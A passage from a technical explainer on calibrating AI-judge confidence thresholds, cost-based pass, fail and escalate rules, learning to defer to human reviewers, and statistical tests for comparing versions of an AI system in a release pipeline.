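3. Start with a high threshold. Count the cases at or above it (n) and the wrong verdicts among them (k).
4. Find the highest true error rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases would still have a probability of at least δ. This rate is the upper bound.
5. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold a little and repeat steps 3 and 4. Stop the first time the bound exceeds α, and keep the threshold before that one.
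6. On new cases, accept the verdicts at or above the chosen threshold, λ, and hand over the rest.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold satisfies

P(verdict matches the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

For example, let α and δ both be 10%. At a threshold of 0.90, the judge is wrong on 12 of 200 cases, a measured error rate of 6%. The upper bound is about 8.8%, so the procedure continues. At 0.80, the judge is wrong on 24 of 300 cases. The measured rate of 8% is still under the target, but the upper bound is about 10.4%, so the procedure stops and keeps 0.90.

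Stopping at the first failure matters because a team that tried fifty thresholds and kept the best would probably pick one that looked good by chance. A procedure that stops at the first failure can end on an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly accepts the first unsafe one it reaches, which has a probability of at most δ. However, the starting threshold must leave enough cases to test. Ten cases without an error give an upper bound of 21% on the error rate, which would stop the procedure immediately in this example.

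"Escalate" in the paper's title means passing a case from a cheap model to a stronger one, each with its own confidence threshold. A case that falls below the strongest model's threshold gets no verdict, and a release gate would send it to a person.

The experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, all long superseded, so the share of cases they decided is mainly of historical interest. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the three-model sequence decided 56% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold based on the measured error rate, decided a similar 58% of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the sequence decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of splits.

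Whether the sequence saved money depended on how many times it called each model. It cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case when it made five calls per model, but about a third less than asking GPT-4 once when it made one call per model. The one-call version still decided 61% of cases.

Cases the judges left undecided were also harder for people. Human annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on those cases, compared with 90% on the cases the judges decided. Escalating a case to one person therefore does not guarantee a clear answer.

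### Conformal methods and other successors

The method works best when higher confidence means fewer errors. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that with GPT-4 as the judge, agreement with people did not rise steadily with confidence, whether they measured confidence by token probabilities or by the averaged score of Jung and colleagues. They treat this as a weakness in the guarantee, but the argument for stopping at the first failure does not depend on the ranking. The main loss should be coverage, because a few confident mistakes near the top of the ranking can stop the procedure early.

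Jin and colleagues' remedy is to train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. The network takes in the judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples, and is penalised during training for giving a wrong verdict a higher score than a right one. They report that this met the target agreement more often. It could be expensive, because the judge has to run once for every set of examples, and five examples from each of five annotators allow 155 sets.

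Several other successors use conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to provide guarantees without assuming a particular statistical distribution. In its basic form, the method returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a gate, the set could contain "pass", "fail" or both, and a set with both would lead to an escalation. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put an interval around each score a judge gives, and a wide interval indicates doubt.

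Even if a method guarantees that its sets of possible answers contain the right one 90% of the time, more than 10% of its automatic verdicts can be wrong. Suppose it returns both pass and fail for 500 of 1,000 changes and a single answer for the other 500, of which 100 are wrong. The sets contain the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 changes, but 20% of the automatic verdicts are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes this distinction and controls the error rate among accepted answers, which is the rate that matters for a gate.

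*SCOPE* also controls that rate. It allows a threshold only if the sum of (error − α) over the accepted calibration cases is at most −1, where error is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. With α at 10%, each right verdict subtracts 0.1 from the sum and each wrong one adds 0.9. The procedure picks the qualifying threshold that accepts the most cases. If none qualifies, it accepts nothing, which for a gate would mean escalating everything.

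With 200 accepted cases and a target of 10%, this rule allows 19 errors, while the procedure of Jung and colleagues allows only 14 if δ is 10%. *SCOPE* can allow more errors because its guarantee holds on average across all the calibration sets a team might have collected. With any one set, the true error rate can exceed the target. In 1,000 random splits, its average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for a target of 10%, so many individual splits probably exceeded it. A release team usually collects one calibration set and relies on it for months, which is a reason to prefer the stricter guarantee.

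Badshah and colleagues left out cases that people had judged a tie. A release gate cannot leave out its hardest cases, so its coverage would probably be lower.

Two other methods add a step before leaving a case undecided. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the system first makes a shortlist of likely answers. It certifies one if it can, and otherwise abstains or escalates. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and tries again before flagging the case for human review. The experiments did not include the human review. For a code change, the extra evidence could come from running more tests.

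### How many labelled cases a claim needs

Suppose a team labels n automatic passes and finds no defective change among them. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n. With 100 clean cases, the team can claim an error rate below about 3%. A claim of less than 1% needs about 300 clean cases, and less than 0.1% needs about 3,000. If the team finds one error, the 1% claim needs about 473 cases.

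Only labelled changes that the check passed automatically count towards the rule. If the check automatically passes 40% of changes, a random sample needs about 750 changes to contain 300 automatic passes. The cases also have to be independent, so ten revisions of the same merge request do not count as ten cases. If the team changes the prompt after studying the errors, it needs fresh labels to test the new prompt.

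A low error rate among passes can also be due more to good programmers than to the check. If 1% of incoming changes are defective, a gate that passes everything has an error rate of 1%. The team still needs to plant defects to learn what share the check catches.

### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. *SCOPE* states this assumption as exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistical properties. A new programming language, an unfamiliar service or a growing share of AI-written code could break this assumption. Jung and colleagues calibrated on replies from some chatbots and tested on replies from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of splits, with slightly lower coverage. That is encouraging, but switching chatbots is a smaller change than moving from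 web pages to payment code.

A guarantee that holds across all changes may not hold for each kind of change. An overall error rate of 1% could hide a rate of 10% on database migrations if migrations are rare. Naik and colleagues therefore compare candidate judges separately on high-risk groups of cases.

A threshold also applies only to the judge it was calibrated for. A confidence of 0.9 may correspond to a different error rate after a model update, a prompt change, or a switch to an older model, which Cloudflare makes during an overload. Naik and colleagues log the judge, prompt and policy versions with each decision, so a team can at least see which verdicts its calibration covers.

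Collecting new labels can introduce its own bias. Naik and colleagues add the cases that human reviewers resolve to the next set of reference data. These cases help improve a judge, but they are harder than average, so thresholds calibrated only on them would not fit ordinary changes. A team can avoid this by also labelling a random sample of the changes that the check passed or failed on its own.

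Finally, the methods guarantee agreement with the labels, whether or not the labels are right. If reviewers overlook the same timing bugs as the AI check, each change containing one of those bugs counts as a correct pass. If the labels only record whether a reviewer approved the change, the guarantee covers agreement with that reviewer, not the safety of the release. More labels of the same kind would not help, so the team would need evidence from another source, such as tests written after an incident or defects that users report later.

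## Setting the thresholds for pass, fail and escalate

Guarantees like those of Jung and colleagues need a target error rate, and a team can choose one by comparing costs. A false pass may cost thousands of dollars in refunds and repairs. A false block may take some of a programmer's time, and a review may take some of a senior engineer's. If the team also estimates how likely a change is to be defective, it can work out whether passing, failing or escalating the change costs least on average.

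### With a reviewer who is never wrong

Let p be the probability that a change is defective, L the cost of a false pass, B the cost of a false block and R the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly, and that a correct pass or a correct fail costs nothing. The expected costs are:

- pass: pL
- fail: (1 − p)B
- escalate: R

Passing has a lower expected loss than escalating when pL < R, so the check should pass the change when p < R/L. Failing has a lower expected loss than escalating when (1 − p)B < R, so the check should fail the change when p > 1 − R/B. The escalation band lies between these two thresholds.

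The band exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one:

R/L < 1 − R/B

R(1/L + 1/B) < 1

R < LB/(L + B)

If a false pass costs a team $20,000, a false block $500 and a review $50, the team should pass changes with a risk below 50/20,000, or 0.25%, fail those with a risk above 1 − 50/500, or 90%, and escalate the rest. The pass threshold is stricter because a false pass costs as much as 400 reviews, while a false block costs as much as ten.

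If nobody is available to review, only one threshold remains. Passing and failing have the same expected cost when pL = (1 − p)B, which gives p = B/(L + B), or about 2.4%. The expected cost at that point is LB/(L + B), the same limit as in the condition above, or about $488. If the gate always picks the cheaper of pass and fail, the expected cost of a change is never higher than this, so a perfect review is never worth more than $488.

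### With a reviewer who makes mistakes

Suppose the reviewer approves a share m of defective changes and wrongly stops a share f of sound ones. Escalating a change then costs R + pmL + (1 − p)fB. The first term is the cost of the review, the second is the expected cost of missed defects, and the third is the expected cost of stopping sound changes.

Passing is cheaper than escalating when

pL < R + pmL + (1 − p)fB

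p[(1 − m)L + fB] < R + fB

p < (R + fB) / [(1 − m)L + fB]

Failing is cheaper than escalating when

(1 − p)B < R + pmL + (1 − p)fB

(1 − f)B − R < p[mL + (1 − f)B]

p > [(1 − f)B − R] / [mL + (1 − f)B]

If the reviewer misses 30% of defects and wrongly stops 5% of sound changes, the lower threshold becomes 75/14,025, or 0.53%, and the upper one becomes 425/6,475, or 6.6%. The table shows the expected costs for four changes.

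| Risk of a defect | Pass | Fail | Escalate to a perfect reviewer | Escalate to this reviewer | Cheapest with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 | $500 | $50 | $81 | Pass |
| 1% | $200 | $495 | $50 | $135 | Escalate |
| 5% | $1,000 | $475 | $50 | $374 | Escalate |
| 50% | $10,000 | $250 | $50 | $3,063 | Fail |

In the last row, $3,000 of the escalation cost comes from the 15% chance that the change is defective and the reviewer approves it anyway. Failing the change carries only a 50% chance of wasting $500. Review gives a risky change another way into production, and this danger outweighs the chance of rescuing a sound change when the check has already found strong evidence of a defect. This reasoning holds if authors respond to a fail by looking for the defect and repairing it. If they can simply ask a colleague to release the change, a fail has the same effect as an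 escalation.

The upper threshold depends heavily on the miss rate. It would be 29% for a reviewer who missed 5% of defects, 17% for one who missed 10%, and 4% for one who missed 50%. Over the same range, the lower threshold moves only from 0.39% to 0.75%. A team that can measure just one thing about its reviewers should measure what share of defects they miss.

The condition for having a band becomes R < (1 − m − f) × LB/(L + B). With this reviewer, a review is worth at most $317 instead of $488. If m and f add up to 1, the reviewer approves defective changes as often as sound ones, and a review is worth nothing.

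To see how the thresholds affect the total cost, suppose that out of 1,000 changes, 700 have a risk of 0.1%, 200 have 1%, 80 have 5% and 20 have 50%.

| Policy | Reviews | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only, with the threshold at 2.4% | 0 | $97,000 |
| Escalate between 0.53% and 6.6% | 280 | $75,850 |
| Escalate between 0.25% and 90% | 300 | $132,100 |
| Escalate everything | 1,000 | $174,800 |

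The third row applies the thresholds for a perfect reviewer to the reviewer who makes mistakes, and it costs more than having no reviewer. Its entire difference from the second row comes from the 20 riskiest changes, which the gate should have failed. If the reviewers had time for only 80 changes, they should take the ones with a 5% risk, because each of those reviews saves about $101, compared with about $65 for a change with a 1% risk.

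### Where the rule comes from

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates his model, which assigns a penalty to each wrong answer and each refusal. The system should refuse whenever answering has the higher expected penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a refusal, the system answers only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. The formulas for a perfect reviewer give the same result when L = B = 1 and R = c. The check passes changes whose probability of being bad is below c and fails those above 1 − c, which leaves a band to escalate only if c is less than one half.

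In this simple version, both kinds of error carry the same penalty, and every refusal carries one fixed penalty, however hard the case is. Doctors needed a rule for seeking a second opinion that could itself be wrong. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. It derives a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. In a release gate, the reviewer takes the place of the test.

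*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies the same reasoning to LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment, then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. The paper plots the expected value of each option against that probability as a straight line, and the thresholds are the probabilities at which the best option changes. Asking is best at middle probabilities because a needless question annoys the user less than a needless action, but an action the user wants is better without a question first.

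These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should then act only at a higher probability. In a release gate, a false pass may do more harm just before a holiday, when few engineers are available to repair the damage, so both thresholds should fall.

Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, developed a general form of the rule from rough sets, a theory that sorts objects into those that certainly belong to a category, those that certainly don't, and those that might. In *Three-way decisions with probabilistic rough sets* (2010) and related work, he matches these groups to three decisions: accept, reject and defer. His *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the two thresholds as tolerances for wrong acceptance and wrong rejection,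 which he calculates from the losses each decision could cause.

Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, set out the derivation. It starts from six costs, one for each outcome and each true state of the case. For a release gate they are:

| Outcome | Change is defective | Change is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | P_d = L | P_s = 0 |
| Escalate | E_d = R + mL | E_s = R + fB |
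| Fail | F_d = 0 | F_s = B |

In this notation, the upper threshold α, the lower threshold β and the single threshold γ are

α = (F_s − E_s) / [(F_s − E_s) + (E_d − F_d)]

β = (E_s − P_s) / [(E_s − P_s) + (P_d − E_d)]

γ = (F_s − P_s) / [(F_s − P_s) + (P_d − F_d)]

Substituting the costs in the table gives the same thresholds as before. Liu and colleagues also show that when β is below α, γ always lies between them, so a gate with a band does not need γ. Otherwise, there is no band and γ alone separates pass from fail.

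In the general form, a team can replace the two zeros. For example, a correctly failed change may still take up an afternoon of the author's time, which the team can enter as F_d.

### Learning where the reviewer is strong

A single miss rate for all changes is unrealistic, since a reviewer may be good at spotting a wrong price and poor at spotting a timing bug. Suppose one change has a 5% chance of containing a wrong price and another has a 5% chance of containing a timing bug. If the reviewer misses 10% of wrong prices, escalating the first change costs $174 on average, much less than the $475 for failing it. If the reviewer misses 80% of timing bugs, escalating the second change costs $874, more than failing it, so the check should fail the change. If the second change had only a 1% chance of containing a bug, it should pass without a review, because passing would cost $200 and escalating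 $235.

A model can learn such differences from records of reviewers' decisions. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced this problem, which researchers call learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects skin cancer but is often wrong about a rare form without pigment. The model should normally hand such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to the ordinary reject option if the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

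One test of the method used records of criminal defendants to predict reoffending. A second model played the human decision-maker. It had one extra fact about each defendant, but the experimenters reversed 30% of its answers for those below the average age, which made it less accurate overall than the model that deferred to it. The deferring model learned to hand over more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger ones'. The best combination was more accurate than either model alone, so a reviewer who is worse than the check on average can still be worth consulting on the cases they judge better.

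Two thresholds on p cannot account for a decision-maker whose accuracy varies by kind of case, because they depend only on p. When the simulated decision-maker was accurate throughout, thresholds on an existing model worked about as well as a model trained to defer, but they could not be adapted to the inconsistent decision-maker.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors cost the same and human help is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. To train a model to follow this rule, they add "defer" to its list of possible answers and minimise

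−log q(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

where q is the probability the model gives to each option. The second term rewards deferring only on examples that the person got right.

Training the model and the deferral rule together lets the model focus on cases where the person is weak. A simpler approach is to train one model on the task and another to predict when the person will be right, then defer to the person when they seem more likely to be right than the first model. Mozannar and Sontag explain that this can fail when the first model is too small to learn every kind of case, because it will spread its capacity over all of them, including those the person handles perfectly.

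The two approaches were compared on small photographs that crowd workers had labelled, with a simulated average worker who was right 95.2% of the time. With the joint method, the model and worker together were right 96.3% of the time, against 95.1% with the simpler approach. But the joint method also sent 48% of the images to the worker instead of 21%, which is about 23 extra human labels for each error avoided. At $50 per label, that would pay off only if an average error cost more than about $1,160.

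A release team that rents a large language model usually cannot retrain it this way, but it could train a small separate model to predict reviewers' mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag did something similar in the photograph experiment, where only 5,000 of the training images had human labels. They trained a model to predict when the worker would be wrong and used its predictions for another 50,000 images that had no human labels. Records of reviewers approving defects are scarce, but a team can collect them faster by planting defects in escalated changes.

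Reviewers also differ from each other, and some leave. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces how later researchers extended the method to several experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) adds a budget, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary. A small team will rarely have enough records for any of this, but it can still estimate a separate miss rate for each of a few broad types of change and use those rates in the formulas.

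### When the costs are guesses

Few teams know what a false pass costs them, and Liu and colleagues say that estimating the losses is a main difficulty in applying their method. A team can see how much a wrong estimate matters by recalculating the thresholds with other values. The table below does this for the hypothetical 1,000 changes and the reviewer who misses 30% of defects. The true cost of a false pass is $20,000 in every row.

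| Assumed cost of a false pass | Pass below | Fail above | Expected cost of 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5.3% | 40% | $139,000 |
| $10,000 | 1.1% | 12% | $88,900 |
| $20,000 | 0.53% | 6.6% | $75,850 |
| $40,000 | 0.27% | 3.4% | $83,950 |
| $200,000 | 0.05% | 0.7% | $198,700 |

If the guess is off by a factor of two, the bill rises by 11 to 17%, and the gate still costs less than one without a reviewer ($97,000). An error of a factor of ten raises the bill much more. The team therefore needs the right order of magnitude, which it can often find by adding up repair time, refunds and lost sales from past incidents.

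Horvitz points out that thresholds set by feel still imply a set of costs, even if nobody has written them down. Suppose a review costs $50, and a team passes changes with less than a 1% chance of being bad and fails those with more than a 50% chance. If reviewers are always right, these thresholds imply that a false pass costs $5,000 and a false block only $100. Engineers who think $100 is too low should raise the upper threshold.

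The reviewer's error rates limit how wide the escalation band can be. If the reviewer misses a fraction m of defects and wrongly stops a fraction f of sound changes, the odds of a defect at the top of the band can be at most (1 − m)(1 − f)/(mf) times the odds at the bottom, even if reviews are free. For a reviewer who misses 30% of defects and wrongly stops 5% of sound changes, that limit is about 44. No positive costs could justify a band from 1% to 50% with that reviewer, because the odds go from 1:99 to 1:1, a ratio of 99.

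### When the probability is unreliable

The formulas treat p as the true probability, but a real check only estimates it. If a check estimates a 0.4% chance of a defect for changes that are defective 2% of the time, it passes them at an expected cost of $400 each, when escalating would have cost $195.

A team can use a poorly calibrated score as long as higher scores correspond to higher defect rates. The team sorts past changes by score, counts the defects in each group, and sets the thresholds at the scores where the observed defect rate crosses 0.53% and 6.6%. To confirm the lower threshold with 95% confidence, the team needs about 560 labelled changes with no defects.

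It should also look separately at the passed changes closest to the threshold, because an average over all passes can hide their higher risk. If 900 passed changes have a risk of 0.1% and 100 have a risk of 3%, the average is 0.39%. That is below the threshold, even though the check should have escalated the 100 riskier changes.

For a single decision, only the average estimate of p matters, because the expected costs are linear in p. Uncertainty about p is therefore not by itself a reason to widen the band. If a change's risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%, the check should treat it as 1.55%.

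### When rare disasters dominate the cost

Suppose one false pass in 1,000 causes a $15 million outage, and each of the others costs $5,000. The average cost of a false pass is then about $20,000, and three quarters of it comes from the outage. A team with records of 100 false passes has a 90% chance of having no such outage in them. Without one, the team would estimate the average at $5,000 and set the pass threshold at 2.1%, four times too high. Records of near misses and of outages at other companies can correct some of this error.

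The team can also make a false pass less expensive. If a canary catches 90% of defective changes at a cost of $200 each, the average cost of a false pass falls from $20,000 to $2,180, and the escalation band shifts up to 4.8–38%. The check can then pass many changes it would otherwise have escalated. This works only for damage that a canary can contain. A change that deletes customer records may do its harm before any alarm goes off.

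If a false pass on an irreversible database change costs $2 million and everything else stays the same, the expected-cost rule says to fail any change with a risk above 0.07%, which could stop almost all work on the database. The sensible response is to change the inputs, for example by testing the change on a copy of the data or keeping a backup that makes it reversible. Expected cost is also a poor guide when one loss could bankrupt the company, because it treats a single loss of $15 million as equal to 3,000 losses of $5,000. A team can deal with this by never letting the check pass irreversible changes on its own, whatever p is.

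### Separate thresholds for each type of change

Liu and colleagues' oil example shows how much the thresholds depend on the costs of each case. They assigned costs and revenues to eight types of oilfield and calculated separate thresholds for investing, investigating further and staying out. At the same 35% chance of oil, the decision is to invest in two types, investigate three and reject three. The range of probabilities that leads to further investigation runs from 17% to 40% for one type, but is only three percentage points wide for another.

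A release team could do the same for types of change. The figures below are again hypothetical.

| Type of change | False pass | False block | Review | Defects missed | Pass below | Fail above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-page text | $200 | $100 | $50 | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Ordinary code | $20,000 | $500 | $50 | 30% | 0.53% | 6.6% |
| Database migration | $200,000 | $2,000 | $200 | 10% | 0.17% | 7.8% |
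| Urgent security repair | $20,000 | $20,000 | $500 | 30% | 10% | 74% |

In all four rows, the reviewer wrongly stops 5% of sound changes. Help-page edits have no escalation band because the benefit of a review is too small to justify it. False blocks and reviews do more harm for the security repair because they delay fixing the vulnerability. A change with an 8% risk would pass as a help-page edit or a security repair and fail as ordinary code or a migration.

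Fixed rules based on file paths and size limits, like Cloudflare's, could assign changes to these types. Authors should not choose the type themselves, because an author in a hurry has a reason to call a change an urgent repair.

Each additional type leaves less data for the others. To support an automatic pass at 0.17%, the team would need about 1,800 labelled migrations without a defect. At 20 migrations a month, collecting them would take seven and a half years. Until the team has better evidence, it can set the pass threshold for migrations to zero, so that the check fails the riskiest ones and a specialist reviews the rest.

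## Judging an AI system's new version from repeated test runs

For a new version of an AI system, the gate compares a pass rate with a requirement, such as at least 85% acceptable outputs, rather than comparing one item's estimated risk with thresholds as it does for a code change. The team can only estimate the pass rate from a limited number of runs.

### Three outcomes from one interval

If 45 of 50 outputs are acceptable, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could be several points higher or lower. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If a team repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

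Bhardwaj turns this interval into a verdict. The version passes if the whole interval lies at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For n runs with an observed rate p̂, he uses the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), has zero width when every run succeeds. The Wilson interval for 20 successes in 20 runs goes from 84% to 100%, which is more realistic.

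The table applies the rule to Bhardwaj's example, an observed rate of 90% against a required 85%. The intervals are recalculated and differ slightly from the ones he printed, but the verdicts are the same.

| Runs | Acceptable outputs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6–95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6–94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1–93.4% | Pass |

The pass at 200 runs is narrow. With 179 acceptable outputs instead of 180, the lower end would be 84.5% and the result inconclusive.

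With 50 runs, a version needs at least 48 acceptable outputs to pass and fails with 37 or fewer. A version whose outputs are acceptable 90% of the time has an 11% chance of passing. With 200 runs, that chance rises to about 56%, and it would take roughly 470 runs to reach 90%. A team that sets the requirement close to its system's normal performance should therefore expect many inconclusive results.

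The formula also works only if the runs are independent. Suppose a team runs 20 test questions ten times each, and the system answers 18 of them well every time and two badly every time. The total is 180 of 200, which looks like a pass. But the team has learned about only 20 questions, and the interval for 18 of 20 is 70% to 97%. Repeating a question shows how much the system's answers to it vary, but the team needs many different questions to learn how well the system will answer its users.

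### Checking after every run

Runs cost money, so a team may want to recalculate the interval after every run and stop at the first pass. This increases the error rate because each check is another chance for a lucky streak to produce a pass.

Suppose a version's true rate is just under 85%. If the team runs it 100 times and calculates the interval once, the version has a 2.7% chance of passing. If the team instead checks after every run and stops only at a pass, the chance rises to 8.8%. The version passes if its first 22 outputs are all acceptable, which has a 2.8% chance of happening, and later checks account for the rest of the 8.8%.

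The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a check after every run. Bhardwaj adapts it for AI agents. The team chooses a required rate θ and a drop δ that it wants to detect, then keeps a running score:

- each acceptable output adds log[(θ − δ)/θ], a negative number
- each unacceptable output adds log[(1 − θ + δ)/(1 − θ)], a positive number

The version passes when the score falls to log[β/(1 − α)] and fails when it rises to log[(1 − β)/α]. Here α is the tolerated chance of failing a version that meets the requirement, and β is the tolerated chance of passing one that has dropped by δ.

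With θ = 90%, δ = 10 points, α = 5% and β = 10%, an acceptable output lowers the score by 0.118 and an unacceptable one raises it by 0.693. The version passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. It therefore passes if its first 20 outputs are all acceptable. For each unacceptable output, it needs about six more acceptable ones.

The score compares how likely the results are under the two rates. A version passes only when its results so far are at least 9.5 times as likely at a true rate of 90% as at 80%. The probabilities of all sequences that end in a pass add up to at most 1 at a true rate of 90%, so the chance of passing a version with a true rate of 80% is at most 1/9.5, or 10.5%. This limit covers every possible stopping point, so frequent checks cannot raise the error rate above it. The same argument limits the chance of failing a version with a true rate of 90%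 to 5.6%.

In this example, the test needs about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34 runs, but the 34 seems to be a mistake, since his formula gives 54. A version with a true rate of about 85% takes longest, around 80 runs, because its results fit both rates about equally well.

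Wald's test eventually reaches one boundary or the other if the number of runs is unlimited, but a limit can stop it between them, which makes the result inconclusive. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per test scenario in a typical pipeline, to detect drops of 15 points or more. If the required rate is 90% and β is 10%, a version that exactly meets the requirement has only a 59% chance of passing within 30 runs, and most of the other results would be inconclusive. His gate sends inconclusive results to manual review, so a low limit on runs can create a lot of work for reviewers.

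### What the AgentAssay experiments measured

*AgentAssay* is a March 2026 technical report by Bhardwaj, an independent researcher. He tested the method on five language models in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The 7,605 runs cost $227. He reports that Wald's test needed 22 runs instead of 100.

This figure comes from an easy case, because every run in the comparison of testing methods passed and there was no drop in the pass rate to find. Wald's test always stops after the same number of runs when every output is acceptable, which is why the report gives 22 ± 0. The saving would be smaller for a version with occasional failures, and the experiment does not show how often the gate would catch a worse version. The tasks were also small, with models averaging 106 to 561 tokens per run in the main experiments.

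Bhardwaj also compares "behavioural fingerprints", sets of numbers that describe which tools an agent used, how many steps it took and how long its output was. This method reported a change in 86% of checks, while tests of the pass rate reported none. Because he had not planted any regressions, the results do not show whether these changes made the agent worse. He says he is preparing experiments that include them.

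The largest saving the report claims is 100%, from analysing stored records of earlier runs. Bhardwaj himself notes that a new version has no stored records yet, so testing it for regressions still requires new runs.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

Many teams have no fixed requirement and want the new version to be no worse than the old one. Checking this takes more runs than testing against a fixed requirement, because both versions' pass rates are estimates. With α at 5% and β at 10%, Bhardwaj's formula requires 215 runs of each version to detect a drop from 90% to 80%, and about 4,200 to detect a drop from 90% to 88%.

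His gate fails the new version only if the observed drop is statistically significant and at least δ. It passes the version if the drop is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of δ. Any other result is inconclusive.

The requirement for a large observed drop makes the gate more lenient than Bhardwaj claims. Suppose the true drop and δ are both exactly 10 points. With 215 runs of each version, the drop will be significant about 90% of the time, but the observed drop will reach 10 points only about half the time. The gate will therefore fail about half of such versions, whereas Bhardwaj claims to prove that it will fail at least 90%. Most of the others will be inconclusive.

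A smaller drop can stay inconclusive no matter how many runs the team adds. If the true drop is 5 points, more runs will eventually make it statistically significant, but the observed drop will settle near 5 points and never meet the second condition. The team will then have a fairly precise estimate of the drop, and someone has to decide whether the new version's benefits justify it.

### When the judge is biased

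More runs do not correct a biased judge. Suppose an AI judge accepts 95% of good outputs and wrongly accepts 40% of bad ones. If 80% of a version's outputs are good, the judge will accept

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%

of them. After a million runs, the interval would be very narrow, but it would be centred on 84% instead of 80%. If the requirement were 82%, the version would pass with great apparent certainty.

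The same judge accepts only 95% of the outputs of a perfect version. It overstates a version's rate when the true rate is below about 89% and understates it when the true rate is higher. It also makes differences between versions look smaller. A true drop from 80% to 70% appears as a drop from 84% to 78.5%, and the team needs about three times as many runs to detect it.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for these errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

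true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, here 95%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects, here 60%. The corrected rate is (0.84 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44/0.55, or 80%.

A team estimates sensitivity and specificity by having people label some outputs that the judge has also scored. These estimates have errors of their own, and Lee and colleagues include them in the interval. In its simpler form for large samples, their formula gives a margin of

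± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ̂²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where θ̂ is the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of good and bad outputs that people labelled.

Suppose the team has 1,000 runs and labels for 100 good and 100 bad outputs. The interval would be 84% ± 2.3 points if it ignored the judge's errors, and it is 80% ± 8.2 points after correcting for them. At this stage, adding labels can narrow the corrected interval more than adding runs can. With unlimited runs and the same 200 labels, the margin would still be 7.1 points. With unlimited runs and 800 labels, it would be 3.6 points.

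Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling ten outputs of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In this example, the best split of 200 labels is about 128 good outputs and 72 bad ones, which reduces the 7.1 points to 6.9.

*CIGate*, a small open-source tool released in July 2026, applies this correction in release pipelines. It gives no verdict on a measure if the judge is no better than chance or the interval is too wide. But it blocks a merge only when there is high confidence that quality has fallen by more than the tolerance, so many inconclusive results are treated as passes. In the developer's demonstration, which uses a simulated judge, one measure falls from 93.2% to a corrected 76.5%, with an interval from 55.9% to 91.9%, and the tool marks it "ok".

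### Reusing the judge's error rates

Labeling outputs takes time, so a team may want to measure the judge's errors once and use the same correction for every later version. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A new version of the system can change these rates, for example if its mistakes are more convincing.

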